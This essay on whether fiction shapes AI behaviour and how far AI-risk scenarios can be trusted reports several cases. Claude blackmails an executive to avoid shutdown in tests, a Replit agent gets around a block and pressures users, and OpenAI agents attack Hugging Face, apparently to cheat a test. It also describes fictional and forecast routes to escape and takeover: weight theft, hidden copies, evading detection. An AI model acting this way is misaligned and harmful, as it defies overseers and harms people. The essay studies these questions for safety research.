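In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 often resorted to blackmail in a test. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), Claude monitors a fictional company's email and learns that an executive called Kyle Johnson is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models from other companies behaved similarly in such tests.

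In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's account of what caused the blackmail, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations. The training meant to make Claude behave well might have accidentally rewarded blackmail. Bad habits might have carried over from other training, such as coding. Or the safety training might have left a gap, so that Claude fell back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, but in the test Claude was working alone with tools. They say it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. They write that it "most likely learned" these expectations from science fiction.

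Other versions of the claim were stronger or broader. The headline of Leistner (2026), *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, left out the "most likely". In a post on X, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*, Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That would include essays warning about AI as well as novels and film scripts.

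Some evidence comes from a test about sabotaging cancer research, in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. This suggests that safety training had tied good behaviour to the Claude character, and that other names brought out expectations from before that training. The test doesn't show where the model learned them.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to replace the old expectations with better ones. They trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about the constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In one set of experiments, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. None of the stories targeted blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations.

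But good stories could help even if bad stories had not caused the problem. In another experiment, the researchers trained Claude on chats in which it advised users about ethical dilemmas. The chats contained a tenth as much text as the 12,000 stories and reduced misbehaviour on three similar tests from 22% to about 1%. This does not show that bad advice in the training data had caused the misbehaviour. Training Claude twice, once with the science fiction and once without, would test the effect of the stories directly, but Anthropic did not report doing this. Tice and colleagues put the cost of each of their small models at about $35,000, and a commercial model costs far more.

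### Rewards, plots and goals

Critics have told the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes an AI takeover, that such writing could cause the misalignment it warns about. The project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* replies that later training matters much more than stories. Claude, for example, mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, and even seems to share the company's interest in animal rights, which few writers on the internet or robots in fiction care about.

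The AI Futures Project expects rewards for solving hard problems to become a growing influence on AI behavior. Its example is an AI agent from the software company Replit that edited a file after users had told it not to. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate program to get around the block, then tried to persuade users to edit the file for it. An agent could learn this sort of persistence from rewards for finishing tasks, without reading stories about hostile AI. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find out how to cheat on a test, could have learned their behavior the same way.

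The AI Futures Project also discusses a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which fake articles saying that Claude often cheated made it cheat more. Even simple later training removed most of the effect. But one reader replied that a model might still imitate characters it has read about when a situation is very different from its later training. Kutasov and colleagues came to nearly the same conclusion about blackmail, so the AI Futures Project seems too confident about unfamiliar situations, though its argument remains good for tasks that resemble the training.

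Anthropic's case against rewards as the cause is also incomplete. Kutasov and colleagues trained several models further with rewards and found that their behaviour improved, which they took as evidence that rewards had not caused the blackmail. However, they had chosen tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, so the result does not rule out a contribution from rewards for coding or other skills. They also say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encouraged cheating.

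A model also does not need stories about hostile AI to resort to blackmail if its instructions contain a goal. In one blackmail transcript, the model reasoned that its main task was to serve American interests and that it could not do so after a shutdown, so it should use the affair as leverage. This reasoning applies the argument that self-preservation helps with almost any goal to the goal given in the prompt.

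An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would train two sets of models on the same text, except that they would remove stories about hostile AI from one set's text. They would then train half the models in each set on tasks where cheating could earn rewards. Finally, they would test every model on two versions of the same choice, one as dramatic as Anthropic's and one that mentions the affair only in passing, among hundreds of dull emails.

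If stories about AI are the cause, models trained without them should blackmail less, and models trained on them should behave better when the prompt says they are human secretaries. If rewards are the cause, the models that learned to cheat should behave worse in both versions, regardless of which stories they were trained on. If the goal is the cause, removing it from the prompt should make the biggest difference. A large gap between the dramatic and dull versions, even among models trained without hostile AI stories, would suggest that any thriller plot can prompt blackmail. The test would then be a poor guide to behavior in ordinary office work, although real inboxes sometimes mention affairs and dismissals too.

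### Changing what models read

Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples worked much better than filtering out stories about hostile AI. Doing both reduced misaligned answers to 4%, compared with 9% for good examples alone. After later training, the gap narrowed to 7% against 9%. The good examples also lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

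Filtering could also leave a model ignorant of dangers it needs to understand. Raemon, a reader of Turner's post, wants to use slightly superhuman AI to make much more powerful systems safe, and doubts that this would work if the AI didn't know how those systems might fail. He also expects a very capable AI to work out deception for itself. Turner replied that he was not trying to hide the existence of deception, but worried that repeated statements that AIs deceive would make a model more inclined to deceive.

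A commenter on the earlier version of *Alignment Pretraining* also argued that a model that had never read about cheating would probably try it less often during training, but that if it did cheat and was rewarded, it might be more likely to go astray because it would lack the context to see cheating as a mistake. One of the researchers replied that they did not expect to recommend filtering out such material, partly because models without this knowledge would be worse at safety research and at advising policymakers. Many of the researchers' good examples avoid the problem by describing an AI that considers a harmful action, explains its appeal and rejects it.

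Training on good examples might hide bad behaviour instead of removing it. Qureshi, summarising an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, describes a model trained on a mix of harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes. It behaved well in general but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea, even in unrelated contexts. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after training on similar scenarios, but misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from that training. Developers who add good examples therefore need to test models in situations very different from those examples.

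Some people conclude that writers should stop discussing hostile AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, asked Turner to state that developers should change the training and leave public debate alone. Turner resisted at first, saying that whether such writing does more harm than good is an empirical question. He later added a notice saying that pessimists should not stop sharing their opinions, and that self-censorship would make little difference among trillions of tokens of other text. Leaving the problem to developers is sensible, since they choose their training data and can exclude a document without stopping anyone from writing it.

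Others want writers to produce more hopeful stories. Scientific American describes two projects supported by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies. In its Worldbuilding Competition, teams imagine futures with friendly AI, such as one where AI distributes goods fairly. The Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest rewards television scripts about fair uses of AI. The organisers mainly want to influence people rather than AI systems. At 20,000 tokens per script, it would take 250,000 scripts to make up 1% of the pretraining text that Tice and colleagues used. Anthropic used a language model rather than human writers to produce its stories.

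## When does a fictional scenario help in thinking about AI risk?

A fictional scenario can help people by illustrating how something would work, raising a possibility they have overlooked, letting them rehearse a decision, or forecasting what will happen. Each use has its own measure of success, and a scenario that works well for one may be useless for the others.

An illustration succeeds if readers understand the mechanism and could explain it without mentioning the story. In the novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, an AI's moral programming breaks down when conditions change in ways its designer did not foresee. A reader who understands this can ask whether real AI systems have the same weakness, even if nobody ever builds anything like Prime Intellect.

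A scenario can help by showing people a danger they had overlooked, provided the danger still looks possible after they have checked it. It need not be likely. For example, under Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay on fictional evidence realised that robots obeying this law literally would have to lock everyone in padded cells, because people risk harm whenever they climb rocks or eat ice cream. Fiction doesn't reliably supply such ideas, though. Another reader had collected stories about making people more intelligent, and was surprised by how little they contained about its effects.

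A rehearsal succeeds if it improves later decisions or exposes a flaw in a plan while people can still fix it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the United States' terrorism insurance programme, which asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb had spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023. The programme specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction so that insurers could work out which of their customers would be affected. It did not ask them to predict an attack. An AI company could similarly pretend that an outside firm had reported an attack, and time how long its staff took to find out whether the company's own agents were responsible, as OpenAI's were for the attack on Hugging Face.

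Of these uses, only forecasting requires the predicted events to happen about as often as the forecaster says they will. A common measure of this is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. A story can't be scored this way unless it gives probabilities.

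### How three science-fiction writers did as forecasters

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes a study he commissioned from Arb Research on predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction. They were famous for entertaining readers, so he was not simply picking people who had become famous for being right.

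In about eight weeks, Arb collected 475 files containing roughly a third of the three writers' nonfiction, searched them for predictions and, with contractors, scored hundreds of those predictions. Arb ignored the fiction, so the study is evidence of how well these writers predicted the future when they were trying to, not of how often the events in their novels came true.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate | Hit rate on difficult predictions |
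|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

(These predictions all looked at least 30 years ahead, and the hit rates leave out the ambiguous ones.)

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Heinlein predicted in one place that there would still be no cure for the common cold, and in another that medicine would have conquered it. Karnofsky found Asimov's predictions impressive, Heinlein's bad and Clarke's somewhere in between, and thought their combined record was fine.

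The scores are less exact than they look. Asimov's hit rate falls to 35% if we count ambiguous predictions as wrong and rises to 56% if we count them as right. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time span of the same writer's dated ones. The scorers also had to guess, decades later, how far each prediction had gone beyond what people believed at the time. Some of the hits were easy, such as Heinlein's correct prediction that there would be no time travel.

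Karnofsky acknowledges that there is no clear benchmark for a good score. One useful benchmark would be how often an ordinary well-informed person would have been right about the same questions. Arb also did not try to record how confident the writers were. Asimov's average Brier score would have been about 0.25 if he had been 44% sure of every prediction, but about 0.46 if he had been 90% sure, which is much worse than saying 50% every time.

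Different scorers can also reach very different results. The blogger Dan Luu graded futurists from a list on Wikipedia, and the best of those with enough clear predictions was right only 10% of the time. Luu gave the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% on a set of predictions that the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had scored at 86%. Karnofsky cites two other assessments, which covered predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. His predictions for 2009 were true about as often as they were false, but for 2019, false predictions outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

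Luu concluded that accurate forecasters know their subjects in detail and study their own mistakes, whereas the futurists tended to apply one or two big ideas to everything. This is plausible, but he picked his accurate forecasters from memory, which he admits could have biased the comparison. One of them, the economist Bryan Caplan, reports winning all 23 of his bets. Caplan mostly waited for other people to make rash claims and then bet against those claims, which he could do successfully without foreseeing any great change.

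Accuracy also varies by subject. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* looks at a well-known set of forecasts for the year 2000 by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Judges rated about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication as correct, but no more than half in any other field. An AI scenario might therefore be roughly right about computing but wrong about politics and biology.

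Karnofsky argues that recent forecasts about advanced AI deserve more trust than the three writers' casual remarks, because researchers have surveyed experts, spent thousands of hours on the arguments and practised giving accurate probabilities. He thinks that even forecasts no better than Asimov's would be reason enough to take seriously his claim that AI could make this the most important century for humanity. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the long-term future is completely unpredictable. It gives less support to a detailed scenario, because a story that needs several predictions to come true is less probable than any one of them. This is easy to forget, and the resulting error is called the conjunction fallacy.

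### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI companies automate their own research and, in one of its two endings, lose control of their AI systems. Because the events have dates, people can check the scenario against what actually happens. For example, in the scenario an AI system overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027.

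A simple way to grade a scenario that gives dates is to compare the real pace of change with the predicted pace. Suppose that in a scenario the best score on some test rises from 40 to 80 points in a year, but the real score rises to 72. That is a gain of 32 points instead of 40, or 80% of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event set 24 months after the scenario's publication would happen after 30 months.

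But *AI 2027* predicts that the pace will increase as AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. A small early shortfall could become a long delay if this speed-up never happens, or hardly matter if it does. An average pace can also hide large differences between areas. For example, spending on data centres might be ahead of schedule while the systems' ability to work without supervision is far behind.

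Accurate early predictions would also be weak evidence for the scenario's ending. A forecaster who extends trends in test scores and spending can do well for a year or two without knowing anything about what a superintelligence would want. If the dates for 2025 and 2026 prove accurate, people should trust the authors' judgement of technical progress more, but be only slightly more confident that an AI would deceive its makers and take over. Luu and Diamandis scored Kurzweil's predictions differently, which is also a good reason for someone other than the authors to grade the scenario, using rules fixed in advance.

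### The story of Sable

The story of the fictional AI Sable in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is meant instead to make an argument concrete, so the dates of its events matter much less. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarises the plot. Sable gets around its safeguards, steals its own weights and secretly runs a copy of itself. It gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic, then improves itself into a superintelligence. Finally it invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels, and sends probes into space.

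As an illustration, the story usefully shows where someone could have stopped Sable. Kraus points out that better security might have prevented the theft of the weights, and stricter laboratories might have prevented the pandemic. Sable also begins to think in a language that researchers cannot interpret, which more cautious developers would treat as a warning. Cheap language models could read Sable's messages and notes for signs of a plot. None of these measures is certain to work against a much cleverer opponent, but a reader can at least see that the argument requires them to be missing or to fail.

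Kraus also thinks the story makes the rest of the world implausibly passive. By the time Sable finishes training, it can solve the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Yet its makers do no real safety testing, and there is no meaningful regulation of AI. When intelligence agencies detect Sable's cyberattacks, they blame human hackers. A plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting an AI.

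Yudkowsky and Soares accept in the book's online supplement that public alarm might grow before superintelligence arrives, but argue that humanity is not good at responding to shocks. The attack on Hugging Face gives some support to both points, since OpenAI did trace it to its own agents, but slowly. It is now easy to believe a story in which people take days or weeks to identify the culprit, but harder than when the book came out to believe one in which they never consider AI.

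Barnett and colleagues make the more serious charge that the book uses parables in place of evidence. In the chapter on why AI systems would have the wrong aims, they found about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens, more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company that trains an AI called Mink, and practically no research on real systems. They also object to a parable in the supplement about people who try to enslave baby dragons. Yudkowsky and Soares say it would hardly matter how slowly the dragons grew, because once mature they would all turn on their captors. But dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether growing slowly would make them easier to tame.

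The supplement lists real incidents, including Claude's blackmail in tests, an earlier Claude model's cheating on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares see these as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of these behaviours are human, since people also blackmail, cheat and admire Hitler. They object that the alien-drives theory fits whatever happens and so cannot be tested. Their own alternative has a similar problem, because people have done so many terrible things that almost any misbehaviour by an AI could count as human. An AI that blackmails a company's staff would also be a problem for the company whether its motive was human or alien.

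Readers replied that an argument about systems that don't exist yet has to rely partly on logic. One said that if he could think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, a future AI might think of it too, even if current models could not. Another pointed out that an AI with human aims could still be dangerous, because a superintelligent person with selfish preferences could also cause a disaster. These are good reasons to take the possibility seriously, but they are not enough to support the book's title claim that everyone *will* die. For that, Yudkowsky and Soares would need reasons to think that nearly every way of training a superintelligence leads to disaster, and the parables do not provide any.

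Barnett and colleagues go too far in the other direction when they treat the good behaviour of today's chatbots as direct evidence against the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that a dangerous AI would behave well until it was strong enough to win, so both sides expect good behaviour from a weak system. They differ more clearly over whether AI would reach that strength suddenly. Barnett and colleagues expect many intermediate systems, powerful enough to resist control in some situations but not others, from which developers could learn. It will count against the theory if such systems appear and each correction carries over to the next, more capable generation, and in its favour if corrections repeatedly stop working as the systems improve.

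### Putting a price on imaginary disasters

*Dark Speculation* proposes a way to add the numbers that stories leave out. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. One group writes a detailed story about an AI catastrophe, moving it from the third category to the second. A separate group of underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, then estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. An agency combines the results with estimates for real events, publishes them, and commissions another story.

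The basic sum is

expected loss per year = λ × ξ

where λ is the expected number of such events a year and ξ is the average loss from each. Suppose underwriters think that an attack on a power grid like the one in a story would happen once in 200 years and cost $40 billion. The expected loss is $200 million a year. An analyst who never imagined the attack would leave out the whole amount. If he had a 25% chance of thinking of it anyway, he would leave out $150 million a year on average.

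Carpenter and colleagues call this shortfall a bias, but they measure it against the underwriters' estimate, which could be badly wrong. If the attack would really happen only once in 20,000 years, the correct figure is $2 million a year, and the analyst who ignored the attack would be much closer than the underwriters who spent weeks on it. Carpenter and colleagues therefore can't show mathematically that speculation improves estimates, because they assume that the speculators know more.

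The stories also cannot be used to check the estimates. An insurer who misjudges hurricane damage finds out after the next hurricane, but an imaginary attack produces no real losses to compare with the estimate. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated losses, but assume that they average out to zero. This would be reasonable if each underwriter made different mistakes, but averaging would not help if they all forgot that a power cut would also stop the water pumps. Frequencies are hard to check too, since an event that happens on average once in ten years has about a 14% chance of not happening for twenty.

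Separating the writers from the underwriters is still a good idea, because the underwriters can decide that a catastrophe will almost never happen, however frightening the writers make it. Carpenter and colleagues admit that this works only if the underwriters stay calm. If the story frightens them too, they could raise the total estimate enough to make a regulator ban or delay a useful technology.

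The underwriters also have to decide what range of events the story represents. A bomb at one street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular day is extremely improbable, but a radioactive bomb in some large city is less so. The underwriters need the details to calculate the damage, but an estimate of frequency makes sense only for a group of similar attacks. If they assign the group's frequency to the single story, their estimate will be much too high.

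The method may be more useful for rehearsing a response than for forecasting. Carpenter and colleagues want stories to include a point at which somebody could have prevented the loss. In one of their examples, a terrorist uses AI to help make a poison and spreads it on the New York subway. An AI company that noticed the terrorist's requests could alert security agencies, which could then check laboratories and warn passengers. People can discuss who would raise the alert, and how quickly, without knowing how often such an attack would happen.

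Publishing the results is risky because terrorists could learn from them, and a misaligned AI might read them and choose an attack that nobody had described. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some stories secret, although this would make it harder for defenders to share ideas. They present the scheme as a proposal and say the best way to find out whether it has any value is to try it.

### The fungus story as five claims

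Anders Sandberg, whose talk about killing machines reminded some listeners too much of science fiction, suggested a rule of thumb for citing stories. The story should say something directly relevant, there should be a valid reason to credit it, and the bias it introduces should not interfere too much with people's ability to think rationally about the argument. In a paper on self-copying machines that spread between the stars, he credited Fred Saberhagen's novels with the idea but did not discuss them further, because they contained little else he needed. He thought *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* was a harder case, because the novel could make a real problem easier to understand, but its vividness would probably also make readers overestimate that risk.

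One way to reduce this bias is to turn the story into claims that people could check. Without the meteorite and the mouldy crops, the fungus story becomes a forecast about an AI agent. Each claim in the table assumes that the earlier ones have come true. The dates and thresholds are arbitrary, but without them people might never agree on whether a claim had come true.

| Claim | What would make it more probable | What would make it less probable |
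|---|---|---|
| **Copying:** By the end of 2028, an AI agent copies its own weights to an outside computer and runs them there without human help. | An agent completes the whole process in a test with ordinary defences and no specially made tools. | Newer agents keep failing at the same step. |
| **Access to hardware:** Each copy obtains enough hardware to run more than one further copy, on average. | Test copies earn or steal enough for two more machines before they lose their first. | Cloud companies close most of the copies' accounts before they can pay for another machine. |
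| **Detection:** Nobody notices the copies for at least 30 days. | Security teams fail to find copies that testers have hidden on their networks. | Teams find nearly all the hidden copies within a day. |
| **Response:** Copies are still spreading 90 days after somebody notices them. | In a joint exercise, copies keep coming back after several companies try to remove them. | One software fix or a few closed accounts stop nearly all the copies. |
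| **Harm:** The copies cause at least 1,000 deaths. | In realistic simulations, agents disable hospital or power equipment to finish an ordinary task. | Agents that get loose use up computing time but leave such equipment alone. |

Existing tests of the separate steps provide some evidence about the first claim, but a complete, unaided success would be much more informative than another good score on one step.

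Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much new evidence should change an estimate. Suppose someone gives the detection claim a 20% chance of being true, or odds of one to four. A security team then misses several hidden copies, which is four times as likely if the claim is true. The odds become four to four, or a 50% chance. By contrast, a chatbot's statement that it wants to escape should hardly change anyone's estimate of the first claim, because the chatbot might produce that statement whether or not it could escape.

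The claims also help identify what evidence is still missing. Cloud companies could test the second claim by letting researchers open accounts for test agents and recording how long they last. Testing the fourth claim requires an exercise involving several companies, because one company may remove every copy from its own machines while other copies survive elsewhere.

The claim about harm is the hardest to test. Researchers can't test an agent on a real hospital, so they have to build an imitation, and an agent that recognises the imitation may behave differently. Forecasters also have to estimate separately the chance of a disaster that needs no copying, since none of these claims would have been true of the attack on Hugging Face.
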